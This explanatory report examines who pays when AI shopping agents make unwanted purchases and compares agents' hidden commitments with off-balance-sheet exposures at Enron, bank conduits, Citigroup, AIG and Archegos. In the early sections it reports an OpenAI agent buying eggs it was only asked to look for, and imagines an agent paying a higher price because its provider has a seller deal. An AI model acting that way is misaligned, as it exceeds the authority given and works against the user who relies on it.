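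Such disputes have been slow to reach judgment. The best-known US lawsuit about shopping agents, which Amazon brought against the AI company Perplexity in November 2025, is about whether an agent may enter Amazon's site with a customer's login, not whether the customer must pay for what the agent buys. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites *Mobley v. Workday*, a 2024 decision in which a federal judge in California let a claim proceed that a vendor of AI screening software had acted as an employer's agent. That case was about job applications, and the legal agent was the vendor, a company with money of its own.

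### A purchase within the limit that the user didn't want

These rules do little to help a user whose agent stays within its budget but buys the wrong thing, like the flights for the wrong weekend in Wagman's example. In a real case from early 2025, which Riedl and Desai also discuss, a *Washington Post* columnist asked an OpenAI agent to look for cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for $31.43 including taxes and fees. The columnist had not asked it to buy anything, so the agent lacked actual authority, but the shop saw an ordinary order from a customer's account.

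Even an instruction to buy eggs at the best price can leave an agent's implied authority unclear. Riedl and Desai imagine an agent given this instruction just after a bird flu outbreak, when it must choose between paying a much higher price and returning without a staple food. Reasonable people could disagree about which the user would want, which makes it hard to call the purchase unauthorized afterwards.

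By default, the user bears the loss when an agent makes a purchase the user didn't want. US credit card law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorized use to $50, but it defines unauthorized use as use by another person who has no actual, implied or apparent authority, and from which the cardholder receives no benefit. A purchase by an agent that the user set up and supplied with a card doesn't easily meet that definition. Similarly, under the rules on debit cards and bank transfers, a consumer who gives someone the means to pay is generally responsible for that person's transfers until the consumer tells the bank they are no longer authorized.

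Disputing the payment for other reasons won't usually help either, since the airline provided the flight the agent booked. Consumers in the European Union and the United Kingdom generally have 14 days to withdraw from an online purchase without giving a reason, so they could return unwanted shoes. But that right doesn't cover plane tickets or hotel rooms booked for specific dates, and US law gives online shoppers no general equivalent.

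The company that provides the agent has the best chance of preventing the mistake, because it can fix the cause for every user at once. It could also spread the cost of refunds across its customers. But its contracts usually leave the user to bear the loss. Anthropic's terms, for example, make users responsible for all activity under their accounts. Product liability law is a poor alternative for the user, since it mainly covers injury and damage to property. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, covers software but doesn't compensate people for purely financial losses.

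The provider's case is stronger than its terms may suggest. It can't know that a user's sister is getting married on the other weekend, and a duty to refund every disappointing purchase would invite users to change their minds at its expense. But these reasons don't excuse a provider whose agent ignores a clear instruction or favors the provider over the user. Riedl and Desai describe an agent that finds an item at $425 and at $450 and buys it at the higher price because its provider has a deal with that seller. The user may never notice, because both prices are under their $500 limit. A human agent who did this would breach a duty of loyalty and owe the principal the resulting benefit.

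US regulators haven't settled the matter. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said in September 2026 that liability should fall on the developers or users who instruct an agent, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*. He rejected the idea that agents "break loose" on their own, but asked whether an innocent user should be responsible for a result nobody foresaw. Until a court or legislature decides, a company that uses purchasing agents should assume it will pay for unwanted purchases, and should expect a refund from the vendor only if the contract provides one.

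### Does existing law leave a gap?

The most substantial argument that existing law is adequate comes from the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), an industry-led group of lawyers that publishes statements on how English law applies to new technology. It published its legal statement on AI harms on 7 July 2026. According to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), the statement concludes that English private law can generally deal with these harms, and that an AI system cannot itself be liable because it has no legal personality. Somebody else must therefore be liable, and judges can use familiar doctrines such as negligence to decide who.

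This claim is stronger than it may sound, because the taskforce had difficult systems in mind. Its consultation draft defined AI as "a technology that is autonomous", which CMS's *UKJT consultation* says was meant to capture unpredictable outputs, opaque reasoning and a user's limited control. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified* reports that under the final statement, a business on facts like Air Canada's can't escape responsibility merely because a chatbot produced the false information, and developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for downstream harms they couldn't foresee. That would leave most of the cost with the businesses that deploy agents.

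But the statement does not cover promises as such. *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, the official summary by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, limits it to harm that nobody caused deliberately, and Burges Salmon's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong* notes that it expressly excludes the formation of contracts by AI. A supplier therefore cannot use it to establish whether an agent's order is enforceable. English contract law does have relevant precedents. In a 1971 case about a car park, Lord Denning reasoned that the owner of a ticket machine makes an offer by holding the machine out as ready to take money. English courts also ask how a reasonable person would understand a message, so it matters less that no human wrote it. These principles should be enough to bind an owner whose agent sells goods on the owner's website.

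Blycha and colleagues describe a "legal attribution gap", in which neither the harm nor the value an agent produces can be attributed to a clearly identifiable legal person. Current protocols can show that an agent exists and had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether someone validly granted its authority. Courts can resolve these questions afterwards, but slowly, and the agents may have made many more transactions by then.

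The argument is more convincing when one company runs the agent than when a request passes through several companies' agents. Air Canada had one chatbot on its own website, so identifying the airline didn't require a new legal system. Suppose instead that a traveler's agent asks a travel company's agent for a room, and the travel company's agent passes the request to a third company's booking agent. The room turns out to be for the wrong week. Each company can say that its agent passed on what it received, and the hotel may not know which of them was its customer. Under the Model Law, an action belongs to whoever uses the system for that purpose, which could be more than one of them.

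Blycha and colleagues have a reason to describe the gap as wide, because they also propose the remedy, a registry that ties each agent to an identified legal person and checks its actions against legal terms as it acts. *Moffatt*, which they mention, is evidence that ordinary law can attribute an agent's statements to the company behind it. The gap they identify is mainly a problem of proof, which a company could reduce without a registry by keeping records of who authorized what. For accounting purposes, a company should therefore treat promises its own agents make through its own channels as binding unless it has a specific reason not to. There is real legal doubt about whether promises that pass through several companies' agents are binding, and the company has to assess that doubt along with the trigger.

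### What Anthropic told investors

According to Free Press Journal's account of Reuters' *Anthropic Says Rogue AI Agents Pose Uncertain Legal Risk For Company* (2026), Anthropic told investors in the prospectus for its stock market listing that it is uncertain when, and whether, an agent's action can legally bind the person or organization that deployed it. The company, which sells agents to businesses and consumers, also said it was unsettled whether the law would treat AI systems like online platforms, and whether an agent's actions count as a product, a service or something else. Reuters based its report on a version of the prospectus it had seen by 30 September.

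Anthropic made its filing, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), public on 26 October. Almazora (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands*, reports that the public version warns of claims for product liability, negligence, breach of consumer protection law and failure to warn, including over harm allegedly caused by autonomous agents. It also still leaves open whether the company sells a product or a service. The answer matters because a seller can be strictly liable for a defective product, without proof of carelessness, whereas a customer who complains about a service usually has to show that the provider was careless.

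UETA has allowed electronic agents to form contracts for a quarter of a century, so an agent's action can bind its user. Anthropic's warning about binding obligations is compatible with that rule. Anthropic is warning that nobody can be sure whether a particular action will bind the user, especially if the user never asked for it.

Anthropic could face a claim whichever way a court decides. If an agent's order binds the customer who deployed it, the customer may try to recover the cost from Anthropic. If the order doesn't bind the customer, the supplier may seek compensation from Anthropic instead. Anthropic's customer contracts cap what customers can claim, but the September version warned that these caps might not be "enforceable or adequate" for claims over autonomous agents. A supplier that never signed such a contract would not ordinarily be bound by the caps.

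## How did earlier hidden exposures escape the accounts?

Enron, the banks that backed the commercial paper vehicles of 2007, the insurer AIG and the investment firm Archegos all signed binding contracts that could cost them or their lenders billions if some later event occurred. In each case, an accounting, capital or ownership rule let them report little of this exposure beforehand. Outsiders learned the full amount only when the payments were falling due.

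### Enron's guarantees

Enron, a Houston energy company, was the seventh largest listed company in the United States when it declared bankruptcy on 2 December 2001. It did much of its borrowing through special-purpose entities, companies with a single job, such as holding assets and borrowing against them. Two of these were Osprey Trust, which owed its lenders $2.4 billion, and Marlin Water Trust, which owed $915 million.

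Enron planned to repay these debts by selling assets. If the sales fell short, it had to issue convertible preferred stock to cover the gap. Asset Securitization Report's *SEC eyes Enron's structured deals* describes this duty as the bondholders' main protection. If the stock didn't raise enough, Enron had to pay the rest in cash, so it had in effect guaranteed the debt.

The duty would fall due early if a rating agency cut Enron's credit rating below investment grade, the minimum many funds require for bonds they hold, while its share price was under a set level. That level was $59.78 for Osprey and $34.13 for Marlin, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Enron faces Nov. 26 deadline on partnership collateral* (2001). Credit Suisse First Boston's *Enron Third Quarter Earnings and Investor Call Update* (24 October 2001) put the contingent obligations at $3.4 billion, gave the trigger a "low probability"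 and rated the bonds "Attractive". Enron's shares had already fallen below both prices, so whether the duty fell due early depended only on the credit rating, which was still three notches above junk.

That rating was a poor guide to the danger. IJGlobal, a finance publication, quotes the rating agency Standard & Poor's on why it didn't usually count such triggers: "To lower a rating because we might lower it makes little sense." That was reasonable, but it meant investors were judging the chance of a downgrade from a rating that left out the effects of a downgrade. The falling share price also made the promise more expensive to keep. To raise $2.4 billion, Enron would have had to issue about 40 million shares at $59.78 each, or about 265 million at $9.06, the price on 19 November.

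At the time, a US company could generally leave a special-purpose entity off its balance sheet if an outside investor controlled it and had put in equity worth at least 3% of its assets. Some of Enron's entities turned out not to qualify. On 8 November, Enron restated four years of accounts to include them, which cut its reported profits by about $586 million and added $2.59 billion of debt.

The accounting differed even between Osprey and Marlin, because it depended on the form of the promise. Credit Suisse First Boston's *10-Q Raises Further Concerns* (2001) explains that Enron's promise to issue more shares for Osprey counted as a derivative, a contract whose value depends on the price of something else. Companies must record derivatives at fair value, so the falling share price was likely to reduce Enron's reported earnings by about $700 million. The preferred stock behind Marlin didn't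 count as outstanding, and as the analyst understood it, the similar promise there would produce no charge.

Osprey and Marlin were publicly known by October, when bond specialists were writing about them. But Enron's quarterly filing of 19 November showed how much else would soon fall due, including a $690 million note. A recent cut in Enron's credit rating had made the note repayable within a week unless the company posted collateral. Credit Suisse First Boston wrote that Enron itself had apparently only just noticed this. The analyst now counted about $9.3 billion of debts and other obligations due within a year. Dynegy, a rival energy company, had just agreed to buy Enron. Asked whether Dynegy had known about the note, its spokesman would say only that the company was still examining Enron's affairs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Enron's Shares Fall on Debt Concerns*.

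On 28 November the agencies cut Enron's rating to junk, and Dynegy withdrew. Enron filed for bankruptcy four days later, less than six weeks after the analyst had called the trigger unlikely. An internal Enron presentation, which the Justice Department later published as an exhibit, lists "too much leverage tied to stock price" among the company's problems and names Osprey, Marlin and a set of contracts on Enron's own shares. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002) finds that the board knowingly allowed billions of dollars of off-the-books activity to make the company look healthier than it was.

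### The bank vehicles of 2007

Banks ran much larger off-balance-sheet vehicles, called conduits. A conduit bought loans and bonds that typically lasted three to five years. It paid for them by selling commercial paper, short-term debt that usually matured in 30 days or less, and repaid the old paper by selling new paper. *Securitization without risk transfer* (Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez, 2013) uses reports from the rating agency Moody's to cover almost every conduit from 2001 to 2009.

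The paper's buyers were mainly money market funds, which wanted a safe investment, so the banks guaranteed it. Under the most common form, a liquidity guarantee, the bank had to buy back maturing paper at full value unless the conduit's assets were in default. This exception rarely applied because banks tied the definition of default to a slow-moving measure, such as the share of borrowers behind on their payments, and the paper almost always matured before that measure showed a default. In practice, banks therefore had to buy back the paper when investors refused to buy new paper, whatever their reason.

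A capital rule made these guarantees cheap. Banks must fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, known as capital, which absorbs losses first. For ordinary loans, the requirement was roughly $8 per $100. US regulators at first required no capital for liquidity guarantees, on the theory that they covered temporary cash shortages and not bad loans. From 2004 they counted 10% of the guaranteed amount (the credit conversion factor). This raised the requirement to about 80 cents per $100, although the bank still bore nearly all the risk of the full $100.

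After Enron's collapse, the US Financial Accounting Standards Board told banks to put conduits on their balance sheets, but its test depended on who bore the expected loss, which is the chance of default multiplied by the loss if it happens. Because defaults had been rare, the expected loss was tiny. A bank could sell it to an outside investor as an "expected loss note", worth about 0.1% of the conduit's assets, and take the whole conduit off its balance sheet. Citigroup restructured two conduits with about $93 billion of paper this way, leaving less than $1 billion of conduit assets on its books.

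Lawrence Smith, a FASB board member, told a hearing in September 2008 that the board had expected the calculation to identify who really controlled a vehicle, but people had "engineered around the math". He said the parties had virtually ignored the risks that funding would dry up and that abandoning a vehicle would damage their reputations. The hearing is recorded in the Senate Banking Committee's *Transparency in Accounting* (2010).

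Acharya and colleagues have good evidence that saving capital was an important motive. The market stopped growing in late 2001, when FASB began its review, and picked up again in late 2004, after regulators had confirmed the low requirement. Spain and Portugal required the same capital for conduit assets as for ordinary loans, and banks there sponsored no conduits. Banks with less equity relative to their assets gave more liquidity guarantees. To check whether thinly capitalized banks simply liked the business, the researchers repeated the test for credit guarantees, which covered almost the same risks but saved no capital, and found no such relationship.

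By July 2007, conduits had $1.3 trillion of paper outstanding, twice as much as in January 2004. Their paper was then the largest money market instrument in the United States. On 9 August, the French bank BNP Paribas stopped withdrawals from three funds because it could no longer value their mortgage securities. Within a day, the extra interest that conduits paid on overnight paper rose from 0.1 to 1.5 percentage points. Many investors stopped buying, and by December the amount outstanding had fallen to $833 billion.

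The banks bore most of the losses. No investor with a liquidity guarantee lost money, and only 2.5% of all the paper outstanding in July 2007 had defaulted by the end of 2008. Acharya and colleagues estimated that banks and other sponsors lost $68 billion to $204 billion, while outside investors lost less than $6 billion. These figures are rough because the researchers had no data on actual losses and assumed that conduit assets lost 5% to 15% of their value. The split between banks and investors is much better established than the totals, since it follows from who had been repaid.

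The banks had earned very little for taking this risk. The few that reported their conduit revenue separately received about 0.1% of the guaranteed amount a year. At the lower assumed loss rate, the losses from one crisis equaled 50 years of these fees.

Some banks also covered debt they hadn't guaranteed. Structured investment vehicles, a type of conduit, issued commercial paper and also longer-term debt that had no bank guarantee. Thiemann (2011) recounts in *Regulating the off-balance sheet exposure of banks* that banks such as Citigroup had nevertheless taken back assets from almost all of these vehicles, worth $400 billion, by February 2008. A register of legally binding promises would have missed part of that cost.

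### Citigroup's $13 billion

Citigroup was the largest sponsor, with $92.7 billion of conduit paper at the start of 2007 against $90.9 billion of regulatory capital. It had also promised to buy paper from another kind of vehicle, the collateralized debt obligation (CDO). A CDO holds a pool of assets, here mostly bonds backed by subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with weak credit), and divides the income into slices. The "super senior" slice is paid first, so it loses money only after all the others have.

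Some of Citigroup's CDOs financed this slice with commercial paper, and Citigroup gave them what it called liquidity puts. If a CDO could no longer sell the paper below a certain interest rate, Citigroup had to buy it. Acharya and colleagues left CDOs out of their data, so the $92.7 billion doesn't include these promises.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued Citigroup in 2010 over what it had told investors. According to the SEC's *Complaint* (2010), Citigroup said in July 2007 that its investment bank had cut its subprime exposure from $24 billion to $13 billion in six months, when the actual figure was more than $50 billion. The $13 billion left out the liquidity puts and the super senior slices Citigroup owned. Citigroup achieved part of the apparent reduction by repackaging unsold subprime assets into new CDOs and keeping the super senior slices.

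Citigroup knew the amounts by April 2007, when its investment bank gave senior managers a document listing $14.6 billion of super senior slices and $23.2 billion of liquidity puts. According to the document, the investment bank excluded both from its own analysis of subprime exposure because it considered the risk of default "extremely small".

This reasoning confused the likelihood of a loss with the amount exposed to it. For the puts, it was also based on the wrong event, because Citigroup would have to buy the paper if investors stopped wanting it, whether or not any mortgage had defaulted. Investors stopped wanting it in August, and by mid-September Citigroup had bought about $25 billion of the paper, nearly all that the puts covered.

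Citigroup still told investors in October that its exposure was slightly below $13 billion. While staff were drafting the first of that month's two announcements, an officer of the investment bank pointed out that listeners might take this figure for the total. The officer then suggested deleting a passage about the highest-rated slices so that nobody would ask about them. The final script still mentioned the slices but gave no amount. On 4 November, Citigroup disclosed about $55 billion of exposure and an estimated loss of $8 billion to $11 billion since the end of September. It later paid a $75 million penalty without admitting or denying the allegations, according to NYU Law's record of the case.

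### AIG's collateral

AIG, one of the world's largest insurers, had taken on similar risks through its subsidiary AIG Financial Products, which sold credit default swaps. The seller of a credit default swap collects a regular fee and agrees to compensate the buyer if a bond or loan defaults. By the end of 2007, the subsidiary's swaps covered $527 billion of super senior slices, including about $78 billion in CDOs of the kind Citigroup held.

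Many of the CDO swaps also required AIG to post collateral (cash or securities that guarantee payment) if the market value of the CDOs fell far enough, or if a rating agency downgraded the CDOs or AIG itself. A buyer could therefore demand billions from AIG while the CDO was still making every payment.

AIG's annual reports gave the total face value of the swaps, so they weren't entirely hidden. But companies record derivatives at fair value, not at the most they could cost, and until the second half of 2007 AIG's estimates of default risk gave it no reason to record a loss. State insurance regulators didn't treat the swaps as insurance, so AIG didn't have to set aside reserves as it would for a home or life insurance policy. A federal law from 2000 had also left swaps like these largely unregulated.

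Goldman Sachs, which had bought swaps from AIG, asked for $1.8 billion of collateral on 27 July 2007. Several of AIG's most senior executives later told the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that they hadn't known about the collateral terms until such demands began. On 9 August, the head of the AIG subsidiary that sold the swaps told investors that he could hardly imagine a realistic scenario in which AIG would lose a dollar on them. AIG recorded $11.5 billion of losses on the swaps for 2007.

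On 15 September 2008 the rating agencies downgraded AIG, which entitled the buyers of its credit default swaps to billions more in collateral. The Federal Reserve agreed the next day to lend AIG up to $85 billion. The swaps weren't the only cause, since AIG had also lost cash by lending out securities that belonged to its insurance companies. But the immediate problem with the swaps was the collateral, and AIG could not have worked out how much cash it needed from even an accurate forecast of defaults.

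### Archegos's swaps

Archegos Capital Management invested the personal fortune of its founder, Bill Hwang. It used total return swaps, in which a bank pays the client any gain on a share and the client pays the bank any loss, plus a fee. The bank usually buys the share to protect itself. The client puts up only part of the share's price, called margin, and promises to add more if the price falls.

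By March 2021, Archegos had positions worth about $160 billion, supported by about $36 billion of its own capital. The positions were concentrated in a few companies, including the broadcaster ViacomCBS, so a drop in those share prices would lead several banks to demand more collateral at once.

US investors must report owning more than 5% of a listed company, and large investment managers must list their shareholdings every quarter. Archegos's swaps generally didn't count under either rule, because the banks owned the shares. Anyone looking up ViacomCBS's largest shareholders would have seen banks listed. Each bank knew its own trades with Archegos but had to rely on Archegos for information about the rest. In 2024 a jury convicted Archegos's founder, Bill Hwang, of fraud after prosecutors argued that the firm had lied to its banks about its positions.

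On 22 March 2021, ViacomCBS announced that it would sell new shares, and its share price fell sharply over the next few days. Archegos couldn't meet the margin calls that followed. On a joint call on 25 March, it told its banks that it still had about $120 billion of positions and no more than $10 billion of its own money. The banks lost more than $10 billion in total, though those that sold their shares fastest lost little. Credit Suisse lost about $5.5 billion on a client that had brought in about $17.5 million of revenue the year before.

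| Case | Promise | Trigger | Why little of it showed | Size | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron, 2001 | Issue shares or pay cash to cover two trusts' debts | Rating below investment grade and a low share price | The trusts were off the balance sheet under the 3% equity practice | $3.3 billion for the two trusts | Downgrades and a quarterly filing |
| Bank conduits, 2007 | Buy back commercial paper at full value | Investors stop buying new paper | Expected-loss test in accounting; capital rule counted 10% | $1.3 trillion of paper | Investors stopped buying in August 2007 |
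| AIG, 2008 | Post collateral on credit default swaps | Lower CDO prices or a downgrade | Fair value near zero; no insurance reserves | $527 billion face value, $78 billion on CDOs | Collateral demands, then a Federal Reserve loan |
| Archegos, 2021 | Add margin as share prices fall | A fall in a few share prices | Swaps didn't count as owning shares | $160 billion of positions | Missed margin calls |

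### How far the comparison holds for AI agents

These four cases are famous because they went wrong. Companies routinely give guarantees that never cost them anything, so the cases can't show how often a hidden exposure leads to a loss. They are more useful as evidence of how large sums go unreported, and several of the conditions that allowed this also apply to agents.

Enron's analyst, Citigroup and AIG all gave low probabilities. Citigroup and AIG based theirs on whether a bond would default, but their contracts depended on the bond's price or on demand for it. The fictional wholesaler would make a similar mistake if it judged its price-match promises by how seldom customers check prices today, because customers' own agents may start checking for them.

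A low probability also carries a different risk when many commitments share a trigger. Suppose each of the wholesaler's 50 standing orders, worth $50,000 apiece, has a 2% chance of triggering in a given month. If the orders are independent, the wholesaler will exceed its board's $250,000 tolerance about once in 2,000 months. If all 50 depend on the same price alert, it will spend the full $2.5 million about once in 50 months. The average monthly spending is $50,000 either way, so a manager who looked only at the average would see no difference. Enron's commitments shared a trigger in its own share price, and Archegos's in the share price of ViacomCBS. AI agents can also link commitments because copies of one model tend to respond to the same message in the same way, as Mohammadi and Bindschaedler found in recorded test runs.

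Archegos could add up its own positions, although nobody outside it could. A company whose agents' commitments are scattered across several vendors' systems and chat transcripts may not be able to add them up. That problem is closer to Enron's $690 million note or AIG's collateral terms, which were in signed contracts that senior people apparently hadn't read closely enough. A rule requiring the company to report its total would have worked quite well against Archegos, if Archegos had told the truth, but with agents, somebody first has to find the commitments.

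Rules that examine one item at a time can miss the total exposure, and this problem also applies to AI agents. The 3% practice applied to each of Enron's entities separately, and FASB's test applied to one conduit at a time. A payment system that checks each of the wholesaler's 50 orders against a $50,000 limit will approve them all. IAS 37's requirement to assess similar obligations as a class helps with the price-match promises, but not with standing orders.

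In other respects, most obviously size, agents' commitments are much less dangerous. The average conduit had about $4 billion of paper, while an agent's commitment may be a $40 refund. Small amounts do make it easier to dismiss each commitment as immaterial, but it would take an enormous number of refunds to cause losses like AIG's. Enron, the banks and Archegos also borrowed on a scale that threatened their survival or their lenders' profits, whereas a wholesaler that buys too much stock still owns the stock.

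Agents' commitments also tend to be short-lived. The signed mandate for the gold sneakers expired after an hour, whereas Marlin and Osprey had debts maturing in 2003. If a company stopped its agents from making new commitments, most of its exposure could disappear within days. But short terms limit exposure only if the commitments end. Conduit paper often lasted less than a month, but the banks' guarantees continued as the conduits sold new paper, and the frequent renewals let investors leave all at once. A standing order that renews every month, or an access token that the agent can keep refreshing, is in practice a long commitment.

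Software normally records what an agent does, so its commitments should be easier to find than a clause in an old loan agreement. These logs will help a company that wants to count its agents' commitments, but the company still decides which ones to count. Citigroup had excellent records, and its managers had the $37.8 billion figure in a document seven months before investors heard about it, but somebody had decided that it didn't belong in the total.

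The biggest difference between these cases and agents' commitments is probably intent. Enron's board allowed transactions that made its finances look better, banks designed conduits to save capital, and Archegos misled its lenders. Companies mostly use agents to save time, and there is no comparable evidence that they use them to hide debts. An honest company whose agents have promised too much has good reason to want an accurate count of those promises, so better records could help more than they would have at Enron.

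That could change if disclosure rules treated agents more leniently than people. Banks moved assets into conduits when the rules made a guarantee cheaper than a loan, but not in Spain and Portugal, where guarantees were no cheaper. If a company had to report purchase commitments signed by its employees but not those signed by its agents, it would have a reason to let the agents sign.

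## Did the rules written after those failures work?

The rules worked in part. US companies disclosed more about their off-balance-sheet entities after Enron, and in 2009 the US accounting board replaced the test that banks had used to keep conduits off their books. But the post-Enron rules did not stop the exposures of 2007 from building up largely unseen. US swap reporting did not cover trades like Archegos's until seven months after the firm failed, and a plan for fuller disclosure of possible losses never took effect.

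### From "may" to "reasonably likely"

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, eight months after Enron's bankruptcy. Section 401(a) required the SEC to make listed companies disclose all material off-balance-sheet arrangements and obligations, including contingent ones, that "may" have a material effect on their finances. The SEC told companies to put this disclosure in management's discussion and analysis, the part of a filing where managers explain the figures.

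The SEC's first proposal took the word "may" almost literally, so a company could leave out an arrangement only if the chance of the trigger, or of a material effect, was remote. Most commenters on this threshold preferred "reasonably likely", the test that already applied to the rest of management's discussion. The SEC's *Summary of Comments* lists 24 supporters of that test and three supporters of the proposed one. Sixteen commenters warned that managers would have to speculate at length about unlikely events, which would tell investors little of use. One noted that fewer events now counted as remote because some once considered remote had since happened.

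The SEC's final rule, *Disclosure in Management's Discussion and Analysis about Off-Balance Sheet Arrangements* (2003), adopted "reasonably likely" as its disclosure threshold. The SEC had found nothing in the legislative history that settled what Congress meant by "may", and it didn't want to bury investors in speculative detail. It considers "reasonably likely" a lower threshold than "more likely than not". According to FindLaw's *SEC Issues Final Rule Regarding Disclosure of Off-Balance Sheet Arrangements*, an SEC commissioner had once interpreted the test as letting a company leave out an event with less than a 40% chance of happening.

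The two thresholds would give different results for the fictional wholesaler. If all 50 of its standing orders depend on one price alert with a 2% chance of triggering each month, the chance over a year is about 22%. That is well above remote, so a listed wholesaler would have had to disclose the orders under the first proposal, if that proposal covered standing orders at all. On the commissioner's reading of the final rule, the wholesaler could have left them out.

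Under the final test, managers first ask whether the trigger is reasonably likely. If they conclude that it isn't, they can stop. If they can't conclude that, they must assume the trigger will happen and consider how much it would cost. Managers can therefore leave out a very large exposure with an unlikely trigger without considering the amount.

In *Testimony Concerning Transparency in Accounting* (2008), SEC officials White and Kroeker explained that a bank might leave a large off-balance-sheet arrangement undisclosed in one period, because it judged a material effect unlikely, and then disclose it later when circumstances changed. This is reasonable if risks grow slowly. In August 2007, however, the conduits' funding costs jumped within a day, and listed companies report only every three months.

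The stricter threshold might not have helped much either. Citigroup's investment bank called the default risk on its liquidity puts "extremely small", so it could also have classified the risk as remote. A requirement to report the most a commitment could cost, however unlikely that loss was, would not have depended on that judgment.

The SEC had proposed something close to this. Companies would have reported their total contingent liabilities and commitments, grouped by type and expiry date, as an expected amount, a range or a maximum. The SEC dropped the idea because, it said, totals would leave out important facts, such as the triggers and their probability. But companies could have reported those facts alongside the totals.

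One provision of the 2003 rule would suit agents well. If a single event would make a company liable under several arrangements, the company had to analyze their combined effect when the analysis would help investors understand it. A credit downgrade, which had helped bring down Enron, could be such an event. A similar provision for agents would require the wholesaler to report its 50 orders as one exposure of $2.5 million.

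The rule's scope was much narrower than this provision suggests. It covered four types of arrangement, such as certain guarantees and certain derivatives on a company's own shares. The proposal had also included any other obligation not fully shown in the accounts, but commenters objected that this would cover routine contracts. Companies also did not have to disclose an arrangement until there was an unconditionally binding agreement or, without one, until the transaction settled. A standing order would have fallen outside the rule because it is not an agreement with anyone.

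### What the SEC removed in 2020

The 2003 rule also required all but small companies to publish a table of their contractual obligations, showing how much fell due within one year, in one to three years, in three to five years, and later. The table had to include purchase obligations, meaning binding orders that specified quantity, price and approximate timing. The table had no materiality threshold, so companies had to count small contracts too. A listed wholesaler would have included its $1.8 million of undelivered purchase orders.

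The SEC removed the table and the separate section on off-balance-sheet arrangements in 2020. *Management's Discussion and Analysis, Selected Financial Data, and Supplementary Financial Information* (2021) explains that the SEC did so because accounting standards had expanded since 2003 and companies were often repeating their notes or just referring readers to them. Companies must still discuss material cash requirements from known obligations, as well as off-balance-sheet commitments, including contingent ones, that are reasonably likely to have a material effect. They can now choose where and how to discuss them.

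The other reason was the work needed to prepare the table. A multinational with hundreds of subsidiaries told the SEC that this took a significant amount of time, even though the company didn't use the information to run its business. Another company needed help from its property, legal, tax, technology and merchandising departments. These complaints apply less to agents' commitments, because software can record an amount when an agent commits to it, and a company that caps its agents' total exposure needs that total every day.

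Some investors and other commenters wanted to keep the table because it showed a company's cash commitments in one place, which they found most useful in a crisis such as the Covid-19 pandemic. The SEC acknowledged that some information could disappear, because accounting standards didn't require companies to assess certain purchase obligations, the type that AI purchasing agents create. Two commissioners, Allison Lee and Caroline Crenshaw, objected that investors would lose "critical insight into supply chain and risk management", according to Thomson Reuters' *SEC Rolls Back Requirements on MD&A Financial Data*.

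The SEC had an example of companies disclosing more than the rule required. Drug companies often agree to pay a compound's licensor if the compound reaches a certain milestone. The 2003 definition didn't cover these payments, but drug companies typically discussed them anyway. Their investors know to ask about milestones, but few investors yet know to ask what a company's AI agents have promised.

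Evidence from the Enron period is less encouraging about general instructions. In January 2002, before Congress acted, the SEC issued a statement reminding companies to discuss their off-balance-sheet entities. It set out objectives but required no specific disclosures. *Enron-Era Disclosure of Off-Balance-Sheet Entities* (Chandra et al., 2006) compared what S&P 500 companies disclosed before and after Enron's collapse and this statement. Before, most companies that sponsored such entities either didn't disclose them or gave little useful information. Afterwards, disclosure increased significantly, but some companies improved far more than others.

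The scandal and the SEC's statement came within weeks of each other, while auditors were asking for clearer guidance, so the comparison can't show how much the statement achieved by itself. Chandra and colleagues think the statement raised the minimum that companies believed they had to disclose. Their results suggest that an instruction to "discuss material agent commitments" would produce a few thorough reports and many thin ones. A rule that named the items to report, such as the maximum cost, the trigger and the expiry date, would leave less room for thin reports.

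### Which vehicles belong on the balance sheet?

FASB, the US accounting board, issued its own response to Enron, Interpretation 46 (FIN 46), in January 2003. It required whoever bore most of a vehicle's expected losses, or stood to receive most of its expected gains, to consolidate it by adding its assets and debts to their own balance sheet. Banks avoided consolidation by selling small notes to outside investors, who took on the expected loss.

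Mellon Financial calculated that loss for its $1.2 billion of conduit assets. The bank had not come close to a loss in 12 years, but Jonathan Widich, who managed the program, told CFO, a magazine for finance executives, that an estimate of zero "wasn't going to cut it with the accountants". His team therefore assumed that every downgraded asset would default, and simulated thousands of combinations of defaults and losses. The expected loss came to less than 0.1% of the assets, or $1.2 million. An investor who took on that expected loss could thus relieve Mellon of the $1.2 billion of assets.

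Mellon's estimate was deliberately cautious and its auditors accepted it, so nothing in this account suggests cheating. FIN 46 called for an estimate of average losses, which Mellon calculated. But banks were in danger of having to buy all of their conduits' paper at once, and a more careful estimate of average losses would not have revealed that danger.

Avoiding consolidation was also cheap. CFO estimated that a note might add $50,000 to the cost of a $100 million deal, not counting one-time legal and accounting fees. If the bank had brought the same assets onto its balance sheet, it would have needed about $8 million of capital. US bank regulators soon weakened the incentive to avoid consolidation. The Federal Reserve and three other agencies issued an interim rule that let banks that consolidated their conduits leave those assets out of their capital calculations.

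FIN 46 had an effect before banks found ways around it. In *Altering Investment Decisions to Manage Financial Reporting Outcomes*, Bens and Monahan (2008) examined how conduit sponsors responded to FIN 46 and a similar Canadian rule. The volume of conduit paper started to fall when FASB first proposed FIN 46, mainly because North American banks sponsored less of it. Those banks also carried out costly restructurings to avoid consolidation, so the prospect of having to show the debt evidently mattered to them. But the market was growing again by late 2004.

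In June 2005, the SEC's staff reported that new structures had emerged to work around FIN 46, according to a summary on the legal news site Mondaq. They suggested that FASB reconsider a test based on who effectively controls a vehicle, an idea FASB had already explored and abandoned. FASB did not propose such a test until 15 September 2008, the day the rating agencies downgraded AIG.

By then two more weaknesses had become clear. White and Kroeker explained that a company generally had to repeat the FIN 46 test only if the vehicle's structure changed or the company bought a further interest in it. A sharp rise in likely losses did not by itself require a new test. A separate accounting standard also prohibited companies from consolidating "qualifying" vehicles, which were passive trusts whose activities were limited and fixed in advance. Many mortgage securities were in such trusts.

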